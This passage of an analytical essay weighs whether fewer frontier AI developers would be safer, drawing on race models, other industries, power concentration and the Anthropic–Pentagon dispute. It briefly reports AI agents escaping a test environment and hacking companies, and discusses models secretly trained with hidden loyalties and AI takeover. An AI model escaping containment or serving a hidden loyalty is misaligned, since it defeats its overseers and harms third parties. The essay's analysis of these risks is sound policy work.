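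Experts and traders can disagree even about the near future. In August 2026, Kalshi had a contract on which developer would lead a programming test called LiveBench at the end of the year. 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026) reports that traders gave Anthropic a nearly 60 percent chance. A panel of eight people, whom it describes as experts, gave Anthropic 35 percent and OpenAI 36.7 percent. They gave 9.5 percent to a company that Kalshi hadn't listed.

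That panel forecast four months ahead, and even the longest forecast in the table covers only a year, so none of them tests whether anyone can predict who will lead in 2030. A useful expert forecast would have to specify how it measures leadership, give a probability for each developer and reserve some probability for a company that doesn't exist yet.

### What investors are betting on

A company's market value is a kind of forecast, because investors pay for the profits they expect it to make, including those many years away. They also have far more at stake than the traders on Polymarket. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put the value of Anthropic, which had gone public, at about $1.2 trillion in late November 2026, and that of OpenAI, which was still private, at $1.25 trillion. In Korinek and Vipra's earlier comparison of AI start-ups, OpenAI was worth far more than any of the others.

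Anthropic's sales were running at $81 billion a year and OpenAI's at about $70 billion. Investors were valuing Anthropic at roughly 15 times annual sales and OpenAI at roughly 18 times, presumably because they expected OpenAI to grow somewhat faster or keep more of its revenue as profit. Part of the difference may also come from comparing a share price that changes daily with a value agreed in a private deal.

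Investors could value the two companies almost equally whether they expect one winner or two. If they think both companies will survive and end up worth $1.2 trillion each, each is worth $1.2 trillion today. Each is also worth $1.2 trillion today if they think one will be worth $2.4 trillion and the other nothing, with even odds on which. An observer could tell these cases apart by applying Gandal and Halaburda's test for Bitcoin and its rivals, which would check whether good news for one company regularly lowers the value of the other, as it should if investors expect a single winner.

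These values have been hard to predict. In early 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* quoted a market forecast that Anthropic would be worth about $550 billion when it listed, less than half of what it was worth that November. Traders then erred the other way. A November copy of Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* shows a 66 percent chance of a value between $1.5 and $1.75 trillion at listing, and only about 2 percent for anything under $1.25 trillion. A fall in the shares after the listing could explain some of the gap between that forecast and the November value. Google's value is an even weaker guide to who will lead, because its investors are mostly buying an advertising business.

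## The case that fewer developers would be safer

In late 2026 the leading developers' best models were so close that a company that stopped work for a few months would probably have lost its place. People who would prefer fewer developers think this closeness is dangerous. They argue that a developer needs a long lead to spend three extra months testing a model without being overtaken. They add that each additional organisation with a dangerous model increases the chance that one of them will lose control of its model or let a thief copy it.

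Many people in the industry agree that competition between developers can make AI more dangerous. Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a commercial "race to the bottom" can make the risks of AI more acute. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies said in a petition that no developer can slow down alone. Amodei and the petitioners want the existing developers to slow down together, not to merge or close. Researchers have tried to work out how much the number of rivals affects the danger.

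### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

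Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is how much it minds losing. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its AI would then succeed with a probability of about s − Δ, so that is what cutting corners is worth to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team will therefore stand aside as long as

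s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which is the same as s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can, since a disaster would ruin its victory, but if it goes above Δ/e the second team will undercut it. So it chooses

s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is more than 1.

When e = 0.5, a leader ahead by 0.2 can set its safety level as high as 0.4, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster. The second team could win by cutting its safety to just under 0.2, but its expected payoff would then be just under 0.2, and it can expect 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 by standing aside. A leader ahead by 0.5 can choose full safety.

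Adding teams matters because it shrinks the gap at the top. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. If n points fall at random on a line of length µ, they cut it into n + 1 pieces of the same average length, so the average gap between the top two teams is µ/(n + 1). With µ = 1 and e = 0.5, their formulas give:

| Teams | Average gap between the top two | Chance that the leader can afford full safety | Chance of disaster |
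|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 25% | 42% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 12.5% | 53% |
| 5 | 0.17 | 3% | 67% |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.1% | 82% |

In the model, a single team would have no competitors, so it would take every precaution and the chance of disaster would be zero. Going from ten teams to five lowers the risk by about 15 percentage points, while going from two to one lowers it by 42 points. The model therefore supports having one developer much more strongly than having a small group of them.

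The percentages depend on µ and e, and nobody knows the right values for AI. A high µ means ability matters more than corner-cutting. If µ is 5 instead of 1, the chance of disaster is 10 percent with two teams and 22 percent with five. How much teams mind losing can matter as much as how many teams there are. When µ is 1, two teams that consider losing as bad as a disaster have a 67 percent chance of causing one, the same as five teams with e = 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend building trust between teams and encouraging them to merge.

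The model also has one race with one prize, while AI developers release a new model every few months and the second-best company earns billions. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. A small lead isn't that decisive in today's AI market, so the pressure to cut corners is probably weaker than in the model. That pressure would grow if developers came to believe that the first company to automate AI research would stay ahead for good.

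### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the more the teams know about capabilities, including their own, the greater the danger tends to be. With three teams, µ = 1 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 53 percent if every team knows all the teams' capabilities and 33 percent if no team knows any, even its own. A team that knows a rival is right behind it has a reason to take fewer safety precautions, while a team without that knowledge chooses its precautions for an average race.

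Adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster, but it can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take large risks, and when capability matters a great deal, adding teams makes a weak winner less likely. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five.

Frontier developers have only partial information about their rivals. Leaderboards compare released models within days, but nobody outside a company knows how good its unreleased ones are. Later work also makes it less clear how information affects risk. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, a competitor that overestimates its rival may put too much into capability, while one that learns it is far behind may give up, which lowers the risk. The effect then depends on whether a developer learns that its rival is close or out of reach.

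### Later models of the race

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety while racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In the model, when the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed and existential risk rises. Firms may keep racing even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained to the University of Chicago's policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so the firm might as well try to win.

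Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude only that consolidation helps in some circumstances. When there are few firms, giving each one more resources can make AGI safer as well as bring it sooner, because firms put some of the extra into safety. Above a critical number of firms, the extra resources raise the risk. Dziuda therefore suggests that governments might limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain.

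Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives numbers for a similar race. A catastrophe at any developer ruins all of them, and each developer decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Gan calculates how much safer one more month of delay would have to make the industry before a developer accepted it. For N developers, that hurdle is

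N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π.

Here r is the monthly cost of waiting for profits (0.25 percent), κ is how much a month's head start helps a developer win the market (7.5 percent), and π is the share of the industry's final value that goes to the winner. The first term grows with N because each developer counts only its own share of the danger it creates. The second grows with N because each developer has more rivals to win the market from.

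| Developers | Hurdle for a month's delay (% a month) | Computing spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 | 11% | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3 | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6 | 95% | 81% |

With one developer, the formula reduces to r, the hurdle that all the developers would use if they maximised their joint profits. The chance of catastrophe is then 6 percent. As in the older model, removing the last rival brings by far the largest gain in safety.

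The 75 percent risk for three developers is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not an estimate from data, and Gan chose κ so that three developers would race at the assumed speed. If the starting figure is 25 percent, removing the race lowers the risk to about 4 percent, which is still a large reduction, but 21 percentage points instead of 69. Gan also assumes in the table that another developer adds danger only by making the others hurry. When Gan instead gives every developer its own fixed source of danger, each may slow down as rivals join, but the total risk still rises in every case with up to five developers.

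Better safety technology doesn't remove the problem, because competitors may respond by taking more risk. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, call this risk compensation in their model of two states racing to deploy a dangerous technology. Suppose a state can deploy a modest system with a 2 percent chance of disaster or a powerful one with a 20 percent chance, and it chooses the modest one. Engineers then halve the risk of the powerful system. If the state finds 10 percent acceptable and switches to the powerful system, the safety work has raised the risk of disaster from 2 percent to 10 percent.

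In Gan's model the effect is smaller. When safety research becomes 25 percent more productive, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent if no developer changed speed. The developers speed up, so it falls only to 66 percent. Racing cancels roughly a quarter to a third of the benefit for larger improvements too, so safety research is still worth doing in this model.

Gan also finds that the race could be stopped without removing any developers, if they all published their discoveries immediately. Nobody could then get ahead, and everyone would slow to the pace that is best for the industry. In practice, developers would keep some research secret, and publication would also help foreign rivals. The finding is still awkward for people who want fewer developers, because the openness that would end the race would also give more people access to dangerous capabilities.

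### Evidence from other industries

These models assume that close rivals skimp on safety. The closest thing to a clean test of this in other industries involves car exhausts. In New York State, private garages test whether cars pollute too much. Drivers want to pass, but a dirty car harms everyone who breathes the air. The state fixes the price of a test, so a garage can't attract customers by charging less.

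*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. It compared pass rates by the number of rivals within 0.2 miles of each garage, adjusting for the cars' make, model, age and mileage. Pass rates were 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points higher for each additional rival. Only 7 percent of cars failed, so with each additional rival, garages passed about one more in every 100 cars that should have failed.

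Busy neighbourhoods might simply have cleaner cars, so the researchers looked for signs of cheating:

- The 442 garages that tested only their own fleets, such as police cars, had no customers to lose. Their pass rates didn't rise with the number of garages nearby.
- The rules made it easier to hide faults in cars built before 2001. Competition raised the pass rate of these cars by about 0.25 points per rival and had almost no effect on newer ones.
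- Garages in their first year responded to each rival about four times as strongly as established ones.

This is good evidence that competition can make firms less careful when customers want leniency. The first rival also seems to have had about three times the average effect, which fits the models, in which the step from one competitor to two matters most. But the number of rivals probably explains only a small part of the cheating. Earlier studies, mostly of an older test that was easier to manipulate, estimated that garages fraudulently passed 20 to 50 percent of the cars that should have failed.

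Carmakers cheat on emissions too. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study in which stronger competition, measured by market share and the number of similar cars on sale, led to more cheating. However, three German carmakers made diesel cars dirtier by cooperating. They agreed to fit small tanks for the fluid that cleans the exhaust, which left more room for luggage. A small group of firms that can coordinate may do so to avoid the cost of safety.

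Banks are a more disputed case. A bank's charter, its licence to operate, is worth more when the bank has few competitors, and a bank with a valuable charter has more to lose by failing. Deposit insurance adds to the temptation to take risks, since insured depositors have little reason to avoid a risky bank. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, tested whether growing competition had made American banks reckless by reducing the value of their charters. A working-paper version, Keeley (1988), used data on 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986. Banks whose charters had lost value held less capital and took more risk.

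In 2005 the economists John Boyd and Gianni De Nicolò argued that less competition could instead make banks riskier. A bank with few competitors charges more for loans, and the higher interest gives its borrowers a reason to take on riskier projects. More of them then default, which makes the bank less safe even if it meant to be careful. Keeley looked only at the bank's choices, while Boyd and De Nicolò looked at how its borrowers respond. Both effects can be real, and which one is larger may differ from one market to another.

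Similarly, a dominant AI developer might test its models more carefully but charge so much that some customers switched to cheaper, less careful suppliers. Keeley's argument also depends on firms having something to lose. Anthropic and OpenAI were each worth over a trillion dollars in November 2026, so on this view they already have a strong reason to avoid disaster, despite competing closely. But their shareholders can't lose more than they invested, while everyone else's losses in a catastrophe could be far greater.

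Nuclear power is a good counterexample to the idea that commercial pressure makes dangerous industries less safe. From the late 1990s, American utilities, which charged regulated prices, sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent companies that had to sell electricity in competitive markets. Some policymakers feared the new owners would neglect safety. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared the change in safety at the reactors that were sold with the change over the same period at those that weren't. Safety improved after the sales, and the reactors produced more electricity.

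The improvement is doubtful, though. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, re-examined the data on emergency shutdowns, corrected what they considered errors, and found much smaller effects. When they excluded 2008 and 2009, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Hausman published a reply. Neither side found that safety got worse, which counts against the original fear that it would.

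Hausman (2014), in *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse*, explains that managers in a competitive market have an interest in avoiding safety incidents, because a reactor that shuts down has no electricity to sell. Reactor owners also weren't racing to be first, and the reactor sales changed how owners earned money rather than simply adding rivals, so this is only a partial test of the race models.

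The main difference between the garages and the reactors seems to be who bears the harm from carelessness. A lenient garage gains a customer while strangers breathe the fumes, whereas a careless reactor operator loses its own revenue. Frontier AI has both kinds of risk. A business that buys a coding agent will leave if the agent keeps deleting its files, so competition should reduce ordinary failures. It does much less to stop a model that is useful to its customers from helping somebody else make a biological weapon, or to prevent a loss of control that harms people who never bought anything.

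Competition doesn't always lead to misconduct, even where customers want leniency. Thanassoulis (2022) shows in theory that firms in a market with many small competitors can avoid misconduct if they respond to newcomers by specialising, or if the people asked to carry it out react emotionally to it. Some AI companies do specialise, but the frontier developers mostly sell the same thing to the same customers.

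### Guarding fewer models

Having more developers creates more opportunities for theft and accidents, even if the developers aren't racing each other. A thief who copies a model's parameters needs only computers to run it. If each developer had an independent 5 percent chance a year of losing its best model to a thief, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be 5 percent with one developer, about 10 percent with two and about 23 percent with five.

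The risk of losing control of a model also grows with the number of developers, because each one that tests dangerous models can make its own mistakes. According to Axios, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two other companies. Amodei writes that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

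The calculation may overstate how much safer fewer developers would be. Thieves who would have divided their efforts among five companies could all attack the only one left. And if five developers merged but kept all their staff, data centres and experiments, the new company would have nearly as many opportunities for accidents as the five had. To improve safety, the merger would have to reduce the number of places where dangerous models are kept or lead to better security at each. Better security is plausible, because a company can develop much of its security once and use it everywhere.

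Open-weight models are a bigger problem for the argument. Once a developer has published a model, nobody can guard it, however few developers there are. Axios mentions the worry that Chinese open-weight models are spreading advanced capabilities beyond the control of any company or government. If open-weight developers reach a given capability six months or a year after the leaders, having fewer leaders contains that capability only until then. That delay may still be valuable, for example by giving software companies time to fix the flaws that a new model can find. Containing the capability permanently would also require open-weight developers to stop publishing models that have it.

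### Whether a leader would use its lead for safety

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader turns its whole lead into safety because the lead has no other use. A real developer could also use its lead to earn more money or get even further ahead. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can choose any speed from a complete pause to a full race. Both firms are in danger whenever the better AI model is more advanced than safety research can handle, and the danger grows with the gap. In one pattern of behaviour they analyse, the follower always races. The leader uses part of its lead to take risks, racing to a chosen distance beyond the safe level, and part to pause until either safety research or its rival catches up.

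Removing all rivals wouldn't fully solve this either. In Gan's model, a 6 percent chance of catastrophe remains because that level of risk is best for the developers. They count their own future profits but not what everyone else would lose, so a developer that cared about the public would presumably accept less risk. A sole developer would also have power that no rival could check, a danger that the race models leave out.

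There is a little evidence on how people behave when they are ahead. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of volunteers chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and earned them more immediately, but raised the chance of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum chance was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after every further round.

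The researchers had planned to test whether people would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60, and whether cautious people would play more safely. They found neither effect. They then looked for other patterns in the choices of 338 participants. The odds of a player choosing the unsafe option nearly doubled if their opponent had just chosen it. Players were also more likely to choose it when they were behind.

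That seems to support the idea that leaders can afford care, but the evidence is weak. The effect of being ahead was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. It also applied after both players had chosen safely, whereas for players who had just made an unsafe choice, the estimates suggest that a bigger lead, if anything, made another slightly more likely. Winners made more unsafe choices than losers on average, as expected when unsafe choices are faster, so the player in front had often got there by taking risks. The setback also hurt only the player who caused it, while the catastrophes that worry AI researchers would hurt everyone.

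Even a careful leader needs enough time to work on safety. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, if developers used it well, could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong. No recent lead has been close to that long. Sales are highly concentrated, but that doesn't let any developer slow down, because in models of the AI race only a lead in capability gives a developer time for safety work.

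### The race between countries

A government could try to create that gap by merging its own developers. This might reduce domestic competition but intensify the contest with other countries, because governments probably mind losing to each other more than companies do. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the second effect can cancel the first. If five companies in two countries, with e = 0.5, merge into two national projects that each consider defeat as bad as a disaster, the chance of disaster stays at 67 percent.

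Stafford and colleagues' results suggest that the effect of a longer lead depends on how far behind the other country is and how hostile the two are. A state that is only moderately hostile, or too far behind to have much chance, doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up, so a merger that lengthened the leader's advantage would make the world safer. A very hostile state that is fairly close behind is willing to use the technology while still behind, and the shared risk would fall if it caught up. The best Chinese models are only months behind the American ones, so if the two governments became hostile enough, a modest increase in the American lead could do more harm than good.

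A larger increase might persuade the other side to give up, but only if it believed it couldn't catch up by copying, stealing or spending more. That is hard to imagine while followers can reproduce the leader's methods within months. A separate RAND model of the international race suggests that countries will still have an incentive to speed up. Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned, according to Axios, that governments afraid of falling behind might tolerate catastrophic risks.

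## The case that a concentrated frontier is more dangerous

In the race models, a developer can use a long lead only to take more care. People who fear a concentrated frontier worry about what else it could do. They assume that advanced AI will do much of the work for which powerful people now depend on others. A developer far ahead of its rivals could keep such AI for itself or hand it to whoever controls the company. Laws and internal rules might not restrain the developer if nobody were strong enough to enforce them. Even if nobody abused the lead, one company's mistakes would affect the whole economy if it ran on that company's models.

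*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classifies the concentration of power as a systemic risk, meaning one that can arise without any AI system behaving badly. A perfectly obedient model could make this risk worse if the wrong people gave it orders.

### How AI could make it easier to seize power

A coup needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the ministries running, and it can collapse if enough of them refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could remove this obstacle by doing the work of the people who might refuse. A head of government could staff the army and the ministries with AI systems that obey one person instead of the law. Someone inside a developer could secretly train a model to serve them, and it would keep serving them in every office that used it. Or a small group could have sole access to AI that plans,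 hacks and designs weapons far better than anyone else's.

Concentration at the frontier worsens some of these dangers more than others. No group has exclusive access while a rival developer sells something nearly as good, because the group's opponents can buy it. Secret loyalties would probably be easier to hide with only one developer, since fewer outsiders would have the skill to find them. But a head of government who wants obedient AI needs only one willing supplier, and a market with five developers is more likely to contain one.

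The danger from exclusive access also requires a very large lead. Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, a working note from a research organisation focused on advanced AI, suggests that if AI speeds up its own development enough, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government. It also lists a less dramatic possibility, in which competitors soon catch up and governments cope.

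The top developers' recent leads look modest when measured in months, but that measure could be misleading, because a company's power over others depends on how much better its AI is at a given moment. If AI research accelerates, a lead of the same number of months can mean a larger gap in capability, which could make it dangerous.

Several developers would mean several groups that might try to seize power, which is a common objection to this argument. But a coup has to overcome opposition, whereas a leaked weapon design does its damage whether or not anyone resists. If one of five developers attempted a coup, the other four could offer the government AI of similar quality to defend itself.

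The protection from having several developers depends on defence being roughly as easy as attack. If a surprise cyberattack could disable every rival's computers, five near-equal developers might be more dangerous than one, because each would have a reason to strike first. Rivals can also collude, as the German carmakers did over their exhaust systems, and a secret agreement is easier to keep between two companies than among ten. In 2026 business spending on AI models was about as concentrated as in a market of two or three equal firms, so the present number of developers may offer less protection than it appears to.

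### One Western project or several

Some people propose merging the West's leading AI developers into one project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Hadshar and Davidson, concludes that a merger would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. Hadshar and Davidson say they are very uncertain, but they warn readers against being confident that a merger would help.

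They accept that a merger would reduce racing between Western companies, but doubt that the gain would be large, because governments could also restrain the race through regulation and because competition sometimes improves safety. For example, a company may publish safety research to look more responsible than its rivals. Teams inside a merged project might also race one another.

A merged Western project could ease or intensify the race with China. It could pool the West's computing power, build a longer lead and later use some of that lead to pause. But China might merge its own developers in response, and stopping at the crucial moment would be politically hard for a project founded to beat China. It is also uncertain whether merging would improve security, because the government could instead provide or require strong protection at several companies.

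Hadshar and Davidson are more confident about the effect on power. A sole project would have more resources than any of several competitors, and less reason to sell its best AI to others. It would also become closer to the government, they point out, because there is only one president, who could give a single project much more attention than each of five. The developer would gain access to the state's resources, and the two would become less independent of each other.

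Supporters of a single project can reply that it could have internal checks, and Hadshar and Davidson describe several. The project could let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them. The law could forbid it to lobby politicians or invest in the media, and require it to disclose what its models can do. In the strictest version, the project would do only the first stage of training and the safety tests, and private companies would do the rest.

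They object that checks like these are policies, which a very powerful project could ignore or persuade the government to drop. A company with rivals has to keep selling good products to survive, whatever the policy is. This seems right, but the objection also applies when there are several developers, because competition depends partly on policy too, especially if one company starts to dominate. A government that couldn't control a single project might not be able to stop one of five companies from getting far ahead of the others.

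For that situation, Hadshar and Davidson suggest making the leader sell cheap access to models close to its best. The government could also require it to sell rivals the parameters of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute. The leader would still be ahead, but it could no longer keep its abilities to itself. A government would have to impose such rules while it could still enforce them.

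People who agree about all these effects may still disagree about merging, because they start from different estimates of how likely AI is to escape human control. Suppose a merger cut that risk by a quarter and raised the chance of a permanent dictatorship by five percentage points. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals at under 10 percent. At 8 percent, the merger would lower that risk by two points, less than the five it adds to the risk of dictatorship. At the 75 percent that Gan borrowed from the AI Futures Project, it would lower the risk of catastrophe by almost 19 points, and the added risk of dictatorship looks worth accepting.

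Hadshar and Davidson say they haven't modelled this trade-off, and they doubt that a merger would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by much. They think how well either arrangement is designed matters more than which one is chosen. A merged project with strong checks could be safer than several companies under bad rules, and the reverse is just as possible.

### When everyone uses the same model

A concentrated frontier can also be dangerous when everyone involved means well. If most hospitals, banks and software companies use versions of one model, a trick that defeats its safeguards works on all their systems, and an unnoticed problem in its training gives those systems the same fault.

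Suppose each family of models has a 5 percent chance a year of developing a serious hidden flaw. The economy could rely on one family or divide its work equally among three. The three might fail independently, or some of their failures might share a cause, such as the same bad training data. In the last row of the table, two of each family's five percentage points of risk come from a common cause that affects all three at once.

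| Models in use | Chance that at least one family fails | Chance that all fail together |
|---|---|---|
| One family | 5% | 5% |
| Three families, independent flaws | 14% | 0.01% |
| Three families, partly shared flaws | 11% | 2% |

The average share of the economy affected is 5 percent in every row. Using several model families makes small failures more common and total failure much rarer. This is safer if the economy can cope with losing a third of its AI but not all of it, since the working models can take over and perhaps help find the flaw. But if a single failure is enough for a catastrophe, as it might be with a model that escapes human control, using three families is more dangerous because it makes such a failure more likely.

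The table also shows how much depends on whether different companies' models fail for the same reasons. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing at random among the three wrong ones would agree only a third of the time.

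Models from the same company were more alike, so using several suppliers adds some variety. But the larger and more accurate models made very similar mistakes even when they came from different companies. Developers probably train on much of the same text and copy one another's methods. This complicates the case against concentration, because the best models matter most, and for them the benefit of having several developers may be smaller than the number of developers suggests.

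The evidence is about wrong answers to test questions, though. It doesn't show how often two companies' models would share a security hole or a harmful goal accidentally produced in training. Those flaws depend more on choices each developer makes separately, such as how it rewards a model during training, so they may overlap less. Nobody seems to have measured that overlap well enough to say which row of the table is closest to the truth.

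*Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) argues that users should stop relying on one general model for everything. It proposes software that sends each request to the most suitable of thousands of models, with other models acting as judges. Most of its authors work for Martian, a company that builds such software, so they have an interest in the conclusion.

One of their arguments rests on Condorcet's jury theorem, a result about majority votes. If three models are each right 90 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority of them is right 97 percent of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is no more accurate than one model. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that votes among today's best models fall between these cases.

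A single company could provide variety by training several models on different data and by different methods, as an airline might buy two types of aircraft so that one fault can't ground the whole fleet. But it would have to pay for the extra training runs itself, and without competitors it might see little reason to.

### How rivals check one another

Few outside testers have the staff and computing power to test a model as thoroughly as another frontier developer could. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's released models and published the results. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help simulated users with harmful requests. With only one frontier developer, nobody with the same expertise would have a commercial reason to look for its mistakes.

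Rivals also give leverage to employees who think their company is being reckless, because a threat to leave is more serious when another developer would hire them right away. The former OpenAI employees who founded Anthropic went further and created a new competitor. Customers can leave too, and those that already pay both Anthropic and OpenAI could quickly move work from one to the other.

These checks help, but each has gaps. Customers leave over faults they notice, and they may not notice a secret loyalty that someone has hidden. Competitors have a reason to exaggerate each other's failures and to keep quiet about weaknesses they share. Quirke and colleagues add that frontier companies have an incentive to under-report the risks of their own models, because each hopes to capture most of the market by releasing first. If so, the prospect of a single winner makes developers less honest now,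 and developers who expected to share the market might have less reason to hide risks.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A dispute between Anthropic and the US government is a useful test of what difference rival developers make. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how it began. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

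Anthropic argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, accused the company of trying to seize a veto over military operations. People who fear concentrated power take both concerns seriously. Anthropic's limits applied to uses of AI that could make a government less dependent on human consent, while Hegseth objected to a private company deciding what an elected government's army may do.

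At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the department had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave the company three days to agree. Otherwise, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

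Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

The courts have disagreed, partly because the government labelled Anthropic a risk under two different laws. In August the California court found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The court also noted that the department was free to buy AI from someone else.

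In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other label by two votes to one, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). The majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because the company supported regulation. It also noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked.

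On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. The September ruling stands until the court agrees.

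Suppose Anthropic had been the only frontier developer. Hegseth couldn't have mentioned other vendors, and excluding Anthropic would have cut the military off from the best AI. Even with alternatives available, the government allowed up to six months to replace Claude. Without them, it would have had to accept Anthropic's terms or try to force the company to drop them. If it accepted them, one company's executives would have decided what the armed forces could do with frontier AI. If it forced the company to comply, the state would have controlled the only frontier models, without the limits their maker thought necessary.

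Something like this may have happened on a small scale in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability. The National Security Agency and NASA began using it within weeks, according to news reports cited by the California court, although the president had ordered agencies to drop the company's products less than two months earlier. The comparison is imperfect because the court had temporarily blocked that order in March. Still, a government seems to find it much harder to drop a developer when nobody else can supply what it offers.

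Competition protected the country from a corporate veto, but it didn't protect Anthropic's limits, because the Pentagon could still get frontier AI elsewhere after Anthropic refused. OpenAI and the department said their agreement had its own safeguards, which Anthropic's chief executive dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo. Whether or not he was right, a government that can choose among several developers can look for the one with the fewest objections. A sole developer's refusal would have been harder to get around, although the government would also have had a stronger reason to take the company over.

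Having rivals still made it easier for Anthropic to resist in one respect. Employees of OpenAI and Google, who understood the technology but worked for neither party, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. If there had been only one frontier developer, nearly all the people who understood the technology best would have worked for a party to the case.

The September ruling may make it easier for the government to pressure any developer, however many there are. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the May hearing, the two judges who later formed the majority suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the government's distrust of the supplier were reason enough to see a risk. All frontier models are somewhat unpredictable, so under this reasoning the government could exclude any company it distrusts. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic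 Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, argues that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk. Anthropic warns that American companies could now face punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

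## Whether it matters which developer leads

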